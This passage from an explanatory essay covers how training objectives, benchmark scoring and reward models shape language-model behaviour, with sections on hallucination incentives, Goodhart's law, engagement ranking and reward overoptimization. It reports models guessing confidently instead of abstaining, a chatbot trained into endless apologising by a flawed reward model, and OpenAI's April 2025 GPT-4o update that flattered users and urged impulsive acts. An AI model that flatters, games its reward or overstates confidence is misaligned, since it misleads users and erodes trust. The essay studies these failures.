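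This does not mean that every system must hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and others that no language model can agree with the truth on all inputs. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Such a program would predict text very poorly, but it would avoid falsehoods by leaving most questions unanswered, so the two claims are compatible.

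### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not done so fully because of how people score models. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can expect

c − k(1 − c)

points from giving it. Answering is better than abstaining only if this is above zero, which means that c must exceed k/(1 + k). With k = 0 the model should never abstain, since even a wild guess might be right. With k = 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, with k = 3 above 75%, and with k = 9 above 90%. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 paper.)

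Most tests use k = 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, another language model grades each reply out of 10. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors.

The table shows how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns give points per 100 questions.

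| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with k = 0 | Score with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

In the first test, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

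The algebra is beyond dispute, but the claim about its effects is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint, accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They have an effect only if developers choose data, methods and models to score well on them. Developers probably do this to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues document only the incentive, not the response to it. The incentive is evidently not decisive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy.

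Training on human ratings can also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their ratings reproduces that preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. If these accounts are right, changing the benchmarks would remove only some of the pressure to guess.

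Asking models to state their confidence would not solve the scoring problem either. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, measures how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on this measure by answering every question wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

### Telling the model the penalty

Researchers have long proposed penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that a test should state the penalty in the question, so that the model can adjust to it as a student does in an exam. This can work only if a model has some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models have this, at least for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

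In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models with the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | No rule stated, k = 0 | Rule stated, k = 0 | Rule stated, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
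| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model, but under ordinary scoring it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the rule, the check improved every score. The reversal in the middle column is less impressive than it looks, because when there was no penalty, Kalai and colleagues used a different check that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

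They also scored the replies in the first column with a penalty of 1 that the models had not been told about. The check raised scores there too, from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5, for example, so even a hidden penalty would make the check worth adopting. When told the rule, the models also changed their own behaviour. Without any check, knowing the rule raised GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The adjustment was far from complete. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

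*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports scores for newer models with a penalty of 9. It used two sets of mechanics problems, half of them sound and half containing a flaw that the model should have pointed out. Stating the scoring rule raised the score in 12 of 16 cases (eight models on two sets each). Claude Opus 4.8 rose from −109 to the highest possible score, 18, on one set, but only from −170 to −106 on the other. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest possible score on both sets without knowing the rule, but with it fell from 20 to 11 on one set, a drop that a single wrong answer could cause. In six cases the model still scored below zero after reading the rule.

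Some of this improvement may be unrelated to the size of the penalty. The rule includes "cannot solve" as a possible reply, which could by itself make a model more likely to treat a problem as faulty. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people seldom state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something. A model that is cautious when a test's instructions call for it may still guess in an ordinary conversation, where it has to estimate how much a mistake would matter.

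### Is a chatbot still a next-token predictor?

A chatbot in 2026 is a next-token predictor in the sense that it still writes by computing a probability for each possible next token. People who call it "just" a next-token predictor usually also mean that it does not really think or understand. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a maths problem is not thinking about either. The essay adds that human brains also learn largely by predicting their next sensory input.

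The essay's best evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model tracks the number of characters in the line as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating these curves. This is next-token prediction, but nobody could have guessed the method from the loss function. The example shows that "it only predicts tokens" is a poor argument against a model understanding what it writes, though one example cannot show that a model does understand.

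The phrase is still useful for explaining certain errors. The birthday example depends only on the cross-entropy loss and on what the data contain, however the model works inside. But that explanation applies to pretraining, and to later stages that use the same loss. Training on rewards gives the same probabilities a different meaning. If the reward for answer x is R(x), training raises the expected reward,

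Σ q(x) R(x)

which is highest when all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. Return to the question that 70% of texts answer with a misconception. A checker that gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for the misconception makes the optimal probability of the misconception 0, whatever the texts say. In pretraining, q(x) is a forecast of what a writer would put. Under a reward, it is only how often the system should give that answer.

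GPT-4 provides evidence of this change. OpenAI's figures, which Kalai and colleagues reprint in the preprint, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Further training can also bring new abilities. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, spelled the word out and found one. Calling both models next-token predictors is accurate but does not help explain the difference.

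Even with checkable rewards, what training measures still differs from whether an answer is correct and useful. A checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else trains the model under the same scoring as the k = 0 exam, so the model should never admit ignorance. Adding a penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining worthwhile, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty teaches the model to use the same confidence threshold for everyone. A model trained with a penalty of k = 3 would learn to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, although a student brainstorming essay topics might want guesses at 20% and a nurse checking a dose might want nothing below 99%. The paper instead puts the required confidence in the prompt during training, so that one model can learn to meet different requirements. It notes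 that an earlier attempt to do this, by Wu and others, failed to produce different behaviour at different targets.

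## Can the objective be separated from the data at all?

Two accounts of the health-cost algorithm, published nine months apart in 2019, seem to disagree about what was wrong with it. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), a conference abstract, traces the bias to the algorithm's objective function and explicitly not to the underlying data. In the journal article, Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that developers needed to change the data, specifically the labels, rather than how they fitted the model.

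### Which side the label is on

Suppose a hospital's table records each patient's cost of care and number of chronic conditions, and the designer of a predictive model switches the label from cost to conditions. This can be described as changing the objective or as changing the data, depending on what "the data" means. If it means the whole table, the data are the same and the designer has changed what the model learns to predict, which is its objective. But the training program receives only the input columns X and one label column Y, and it minimises the average of loss(f(X), Y). If "the data" means what the program receives, the formula is the same and the numbers in Y have changed. The program does the same arithmetic and produces the same model under either description.

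Part of the loss function can also be moved into the data. In an earlier example, squared loss on the logarithm of cost reversed the ranking of two groups of patients. An analyst could get this result either by replacing every label with its logarithm and keeping squared loss, or by leaving the labels alone and using (ln q − ln Y)² as the loss. The two models agree exactly once the first model's predictions are converted back into dollars.

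The abstract also distinguishes choosing a label from measuring it, and this distinction is more useful in practice. If a clerk enters a $5,000 bill as $500, the label is mismeasured, and someone can find the mistake by checking the invoice. Checking invoices would not have revealed the fault in the health algorithm, because the costs could all have been recorded correctly.

### Five copies or five times the loss

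The boundary between the objective and the data can move, because some changes to the data are exactly equivalent to changes to the objective. For example, training adds up the losses on all the rows, so including a row five times is the same as multiplying its loss by five.

Suppose ten patients have identical records and one of them has a stroke. Under cross-entropy the best prediction for all ten is 10%. A designer who worries about missed strokes might multiply the loss on the stroke patient by five, which raises the best prediction to 5/(5 + 9), or about 36%. Another designer might copy the stroke patient's row until it appears five times. The table then has 14 rows, five of them strokes, and the best prediction is again 5/14. The first designer would probably report a change to the loss function and the second a change to the data. (Neither model's output is now the real rate of strokes,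 so anyone who needs that rate has to undo the weighting.)

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, apply this to language models that learn from several sources of text. A developer can give one source more weight in the loss or draw examples from it more often, and the objective is the same either way. Their system attaches a weight to every token. In a demonstration of how to answer a user, the answer's tokens have weight 1 and the instruction's tokens have weight 0, so the model reads the instruction but does not learn to predict it.

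The equivalence holds for the objective, but two training runs may differ. Training programs usually work through the rows in small batches, so a row with a weight of five has one large effect per pass, while five copies have smaller effects at different times. Copying also adds no information, so a model learns less from five copies of one stroke patient's row than from the rows of five different stroke patients. A developer who makes the copies before setting rows aside for testing may test the model on rows it was trained on.

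### Rewards as a way of choosing data

Reinforcement learning seems harder to describe in terms of data, because it scores the model's own answers. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If p(x) is the starting model's probability for answer x, q(x) is the new model's, and b sets the strength of the penalty, training maximises

Σ q(x) R(x) − b Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

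Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the best possible model under this objective. It is

q\*(x) = p(x) exp(R(x)/b) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula to give R(x) = b ln(q\*(x)/p(x)) + b ln Z, and put that into the objective. The starting probabilities cancel, leaving

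b ln Z − b Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/q\*(x))

Training cannot change the first term. The sum in the second term is a divergence, like the one in the analysis of pretraining. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and q\* are the same. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means matching q\*, much as pretraining means matching the text.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and b = 1. The final probabilities are then in the ratio e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, which makes them 0.73 and 0.27. A developer could get the same result without reinforcement learning. The developer samples 2,000 answers from the starting model, about 1,000 of each kind, and keeps all the rewarded ones and a random 368 of the others, since 1/e is about 0.368. Of the 1,368 answers left, 73% are the rewarded kind, and a model that fits them under ordinary cross-entropy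 will give that answer a probability of 0.73. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) links penalised reward maximisation to reward-weighted fine-tuning in this way, and notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check.

The next table gives the best probability for a right answer when that answer has reward 1 and the only alternative has reward 0. The last column uses the earlier case in which 70% of texts repeat a misconception.

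| b | Right answer starts at 50% | Right answer starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 1 | 73% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 76% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With b = 1, the best model still repeats the misconception 46% of the time, even though the checker never rewards it. The penalty depends on the starting model's probabilities, which were learned from the pretraining text, so the pretraining data become part of the objective for a later stage.

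Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence. The starting model serves as the prior belief and exp(R(x)/b) as the evidence. On this view the penalty is part of the inference as well as a safety measure. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) derives it by finding the distribution that would reconcile the starting model with the assumption that its outputs are optimal. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result for entire sequences of states, so it isn't confined to single answers.

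The result describes the best possible model, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice, compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from where it started. A model that stops early need not match q\*. No one could have collected the equivalent data in advance, because it consists of answers that the starting model wrote. If that model gives a brilliant answer a probability of one in a million, then with b = 1 and a reward of 1 the probability rises only to about 2.7 in a million, and an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

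Song and colleagues extend the idea to MaxRL, a kind of reinforcement learning that needs no such penalty. The model writes several answers to a question, a checker marks them, and the trainer applies the pretraining loss only to the right ones. If two answers out of ten are right, each right answer gets a weight of five and the other eight get zero. This training changes the model, so the next batch of answers changes too. REINFORCE, an older method, fits the same right answers but weights each question by the model's success rate, so a question with an 80% success rate counts eight times as much as one with a 10% rate. The apparent difference between the two objectives is therefore also a difference in how often each question appears in the data.

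They conclude that a language model's training as a whole has "a single learning objective driven by an evolving distribution of training data". On this view, separate stages are the case where one data source at a time has all the weight, and a developer can mix the sources instead. In tests on reasoning puzzles with a small model of 124 million parameters, mixed training reached higher accuracy than separate stages for the same total computation.

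The algebra is sound for the kinds of reinforcement learning it covers, but "data" has to include answers that a checker has selected. The checker's rule therefore determines which answers the model trains on. If the rule accepts wrong answers, the model will learn them, whether we call the rule an objective or a filter on the data.

### What was GPT-3's objective?

If part of the objective can become data, it may be unclear what a given model's objective was in the first place. Participants in an online forum tried to settle this for GPT-3 in a thread called *[Probably a noob question]*. They were discussing its "base objective", a term for the criterion that training uses to choose between possible models. The person who started the thread wanted to know what it would mean for GPT-3 to do worse by that criterion in use than it had in training, and listed four candidates:

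- predict the next word;
- predict the next word, supposing that the text is typical of the internet in 2019;
- predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random draw from GPT-3's dataset, with the weights its developers gave each part;
- predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random draw from only those parts of the dataset that GPT-3 happened to see, in the proportions in which it saw them.

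The definitions that mention the dataset are closest to what the developers did, but they don't apply to prompts outside it. The cross-entropy formula uses the share of texts containing the prompt in which each continuation follows it. If no text contains the prompt, that share is zero divided by zero, so GPT-3 cannot do badly on a new prompt by the standard of its own objective. The wider definitions cover new prompts, but they depend on what somebody would have written, which nobody recorded.

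One participant accepted the dataset definition. In their view, there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received on text it never trained on, though we can ask what signal it would have received. They also thought the last two candidates were the same, since researchers use "training data" to mean the text the model actually saw.

This seems right as a description of the training run, and it also fits how developers test models. A loss function can be written down without any data, but an average loss depends on the text it is averaged over. Developers can calculate the loss on any new text, but they have to choose that text themselves, since the training run doesn't determine which text to use.

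Another participant thought this was the wrong question, and proposed asking for GPT-3's "training story", an account of what kind of model the developers want and why their training should produce it instead of something else. People who are optimistic about language models mostly hope that a model will generalise in some better way than just minimising cross-entropy, so learning whether it pursues its training objective would not tell them whether they had succeeded.

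The questioner was wary of this. A philosopher can easily find differences between a written objective and human values, but developers with a story about their model may persuade themselves that it simply does what they meant. Someone replied that such stories already mislead people, and that asking for them openly makes the danger easier to see. The questioner also defended the older vocabulary, arguing that if GPT-3's objective has several reasonable readings, the ambiguity is itself a reason for concern, because a model might learn to pursue one reading while its developers count on another.

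A training story at least records the intended target, but it is a claim about how a model will behave on new prompts, and developers still have to test it.

### Changing one and keeping the other

Experimenters might hope to measure the effects of the objective and the data separately by changing one and fixing the other. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, came fairly close. They trained 50 models of 470 million parameters on text from a single collection of web pages. Some models learned to predict the next token, some to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and others to do both. Every model processed 32 billion tokens, either without repetition or as a smaller sample repeated up to 128 times.

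With 128 repetitions of the training text, the model that only predicted the next token learned fastest but then overfitted badly: it kept improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. The model that only filled in hidden tokens learned slowly but was not harmed by the repetition. A model trained on a mixture of the two tasks learned quickly and kept performing well despite the repetition. With about 16 repetitions or fewer, next-token training did not overfit, and adding a little hidden-token training made almost no difference to ordinary next-token tests. It made a large difference to tests that let the model use the words on both sides, where models that spent between 1/256 and 1/16 of their training on hidden tokens clearly beat models trained only on hidden tokens.

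So the harm from repeating the data depended on the objective. But the researchers did not change the objective alone. The two tasks use the same model and the same text, but differ in which tokens the model can see and which it must predict. If the text were laid out as a table, each task would produce different rows, with different inputs and labels.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*. To compare models with people learning an artificial language, they trained small models with identical architectures on the materials for that language. One predicted the next token, one judged whether sentences were grammatical and was trained on the correct answers, and one did both. Each learned its task well. The prediction model produced new grammatical sentences 91% of the time, and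 the judging model reached 100% accuracy.

The prediction and judging models had little in common internally. When the researchers compared which items each model represented as similar, the correlation between corresponding layers was only about 0.08. The combined model resembled the judging model more than the prediction model, especially in its second layer, where its correlation was 0.54 with the judging model and 0.27 with the prediction model. Yang and colleagues warn that the objective was not the only difference, because the models also needed different inputs and targets. The prediction model, for instance, never received any feedback. A model can't learn from verdicts on sentences unless the verdicts are in its data, so any such comparison is limited in how well it can isolate the effect of the objective.

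Keeping the loss and changing only the data is easier. Song and colleagues point out that pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations share a loss and differ mainly in their data, which is general text for pretraining and instructions paired with good answers for fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers wrote in the InstructGPT paper that following instructions was a different objective from predicting web pages. They used "objective" to mean what they wanted from the model. When they trained on demonstrations, they pursued that aim by changing the text and keeping the same kind of loss.

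### What neither of them contains

The intended target cannot be reclassified as in these examples, so the distinction is not only a matter of wording. Suppose an insurer wants to set aside money for next year's bills and a hospital wants to find its sickest patients. Both use the same claims records, with total cost as the label and squared loss, and run the same program from the same starting point, so they get the same model. The model estimates the quantity the insurer needs, but it has a target mismatch for the hospital, which needs to know how sick patients are rather than how much their care costs.

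Someone with all the data and code could rebuild this model exactly, but could not tell which of the two organisations had ordered it or whether it suited that organisation's purpose. Sometimes the label does record the intended target, as past temperatures do for a weather forecast, but we know that only because we know what the forecast is for.

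## What happens when a prediction is itself used as the objective?

An insurer that predicts its customers' medical bills wants figures close to the real bills. A video site predicts, for example, how many minutes a viewer would spend on each of a million videos, but it then shows the viewer the ones with the highest predictions. The prediction has become an objective, because the site searches for the videos that maximise it. That search tends to find videos whose predictions are too high. A model can therefore be accurate on average across all videos and still be badly wrong about the ones people see.

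### Choosing the highest score

Suppose every item has a true value X, and a model gives it the score X + Z, where Z is the model's error. Value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. The average value of items with score s is then

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its mean. With equal variances the fraction is one half. If the top item scores 4, we should expect its value to be 2, and the other 2 points are error. The model does not overrate items in general, but an item is more likely to come top if its error happens to be positive.

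Anyone who knows the variances can correct the overestimate by halving every score. (A model trained under squared loss with enough data already makes this correction for the quantity it predicts, because it estimates the mean label of similar cases.) Halving every score corrects our expectations but doesn't improve the choice, because the order stays the same. Correcting the scores improves the choice only if some are more reliable than others. If values have a variance of 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies a value of 1.5. A score of 2 with an error variance of 0.1 implies a value of about 1.8, so the item with the lower score is the better bet.

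With normally distributed errors like these, searching through more items still finds better ones. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. The table below compares two invented models. The noisy model's errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the same as the variance of the true values. The glitchy model scores every item correctly except for one in 1,000, which it gives a score of 10 although the true value is 0, the average.

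| Items to choose from | Noisy model: top score | Noisy model: true value | Glitchy model: top score | Glitchy model: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The glitchy model would look better in an ordinary test. Its average error is 0.01, and its root-mean-square error is 0.32, compared with 1 for the noisy model. A test on 300 random items has a 74% chance of including none of the faulty ones. But a search through 10,000 items almost always finds a faulty one and picks it.

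El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of heavily optimising for a score depends on how likely very large errors are (the tails of the error distribution). Depending on the tails, optimising further can be useless for the true goal or harmful to it.

### Goodhart's law

The law in their title comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates it with colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Goodhart's law concerns proxies that get worse when somebody optimises for them,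 whereas the cost of care in the hospital algorithm was a poor proxy from the start.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
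- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes, where optimisation leads. Longer answers to a question may be better up to a page and worse after that.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal. If well-informed people write longer answers, padding an answer will not make it better informed.
- Adversarial: somebody manipulates the proxy for their own ends, as the rat catchers did.

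A correction for one mechanism may not fix the others. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional error as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it, as halving the scores did. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because data from the usual range may contain no sign of them.

### Ranking posts by predicted engagement

Twitter, now X, has about 42 million daily users, who together write roughly 400 million posts a day but each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The company earns money from advertising and wants people to keep using the site. That goal is too general to determine which post to show next, so a program predicts how each user will react to each post.

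In April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's reportedly predicted watch time, likes and comments. The program then combines the predictions into a score, for example

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

where P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company chooses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, report that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. For an insulting political post, the chances are 2% and 1%. With weights of 1 and 27, the photo scores 0.15 and the insult 0.29, so the insult goes first. All four predictions may be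 perfectly accurate, and the user may still have preferred the photo.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what people said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the average difference in answers between the engagement ranking and chronological order, in standard deviations of the chronological answers.

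| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies from the other side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
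| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users said the engagement ranking chose slightly better tweets overall than chronological order did, but worse political tweets. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so time spent was a poor guide to how much people valued the political tweets.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but almost entirely because the new list included fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as in Twitter's top ten. So what people say they want is also an imperfect target if the aim is better political discussion. A variant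 that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. The test used only about twenty tweets per person, about half of them chosen by Twitter for engagement, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Platforms have good reasons to keep using engagement. They record it constantly, whereas few users answer surveys or click "show less", so a model has far more data to predict it from. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, partly because survey answers may not predict behaviour. Milli and colleagues accept that engagement is a valuable signal but want platforms to give more weight to stated preferences. Experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that adding predicted survey answers to a ranking can improve user retention. There is also little evidence of lasting harm to individual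 users' attitudes. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking on polarisation, though they could not show how rankings change what people choose to post.

More recent evidence strengthens the case against relying on engagement alone. Epstein and colleagues studied 715 American X users in autumn 2024, comparing the values they said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values in their feeds. People's values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the ranking promoted. The correlation with promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

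Replies may explain the difference. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't. If users reply in order to argue, a program that gives replies a large weight will show them more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

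In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, and these resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Better rankings may still be compatible with engagement. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* takes its title from the result of a six-month experiment around the 2024 American election. The experiment randomly assigned 9,386 people across three platforms to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings.

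### Training one model to please another

Developers want chatbots to give good answers, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They therefore show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model gives each answer a number, r. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two of these numbers into a probability:

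P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise cross-entropy on the recorded choices, so up to this point the model is an ordinary predictor.

Developers then use r as the objective for the chatbot. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the user receives the one with the highest r. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers more often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons and still fail as an objective, because optimisation concentrates on answers whose scores are much too high. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, so the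 chatbot kept apologising until training collapsed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models on most of the labels, and optimised chatbots against the smaller models. They measured optimisation as d, the square root of the divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original. Under best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

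For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold reward over the original chatbot followed the curve

d(a − bd)

where a determines how fast the reward rises at first, and b how soon it turns down. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero when d = 10. The smaller model's own score goes on rising for much longer, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

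In this example, reaching the peak would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so over-optimisation would not be a practical concern. But with b = 0.2 the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes only about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted results for up to 60,000 with good accuracy. For reinforcement learning, a similar curve with b ln d in place of bd fitted better.

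Larger reward models had smaller values of b under both methods. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to extremal failures, since independent normal errors could have reduced the gains but could not have made the gold reward fall. They did not expect adversarial failures, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. (Whether a model can come to seek reward is a question for the next section.)

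Developers can also train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge answers, found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the original chatbot is then at most

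σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, however cleverly the developer uses the comparisons. Extra data help slowly. If p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%.

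The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results when they tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. This is good evidence for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. But, as in the 2022 experiments, the preferences came from a model, so the results can't show how far people's choices differ from what is good for them.

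### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That difference became important when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which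 had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

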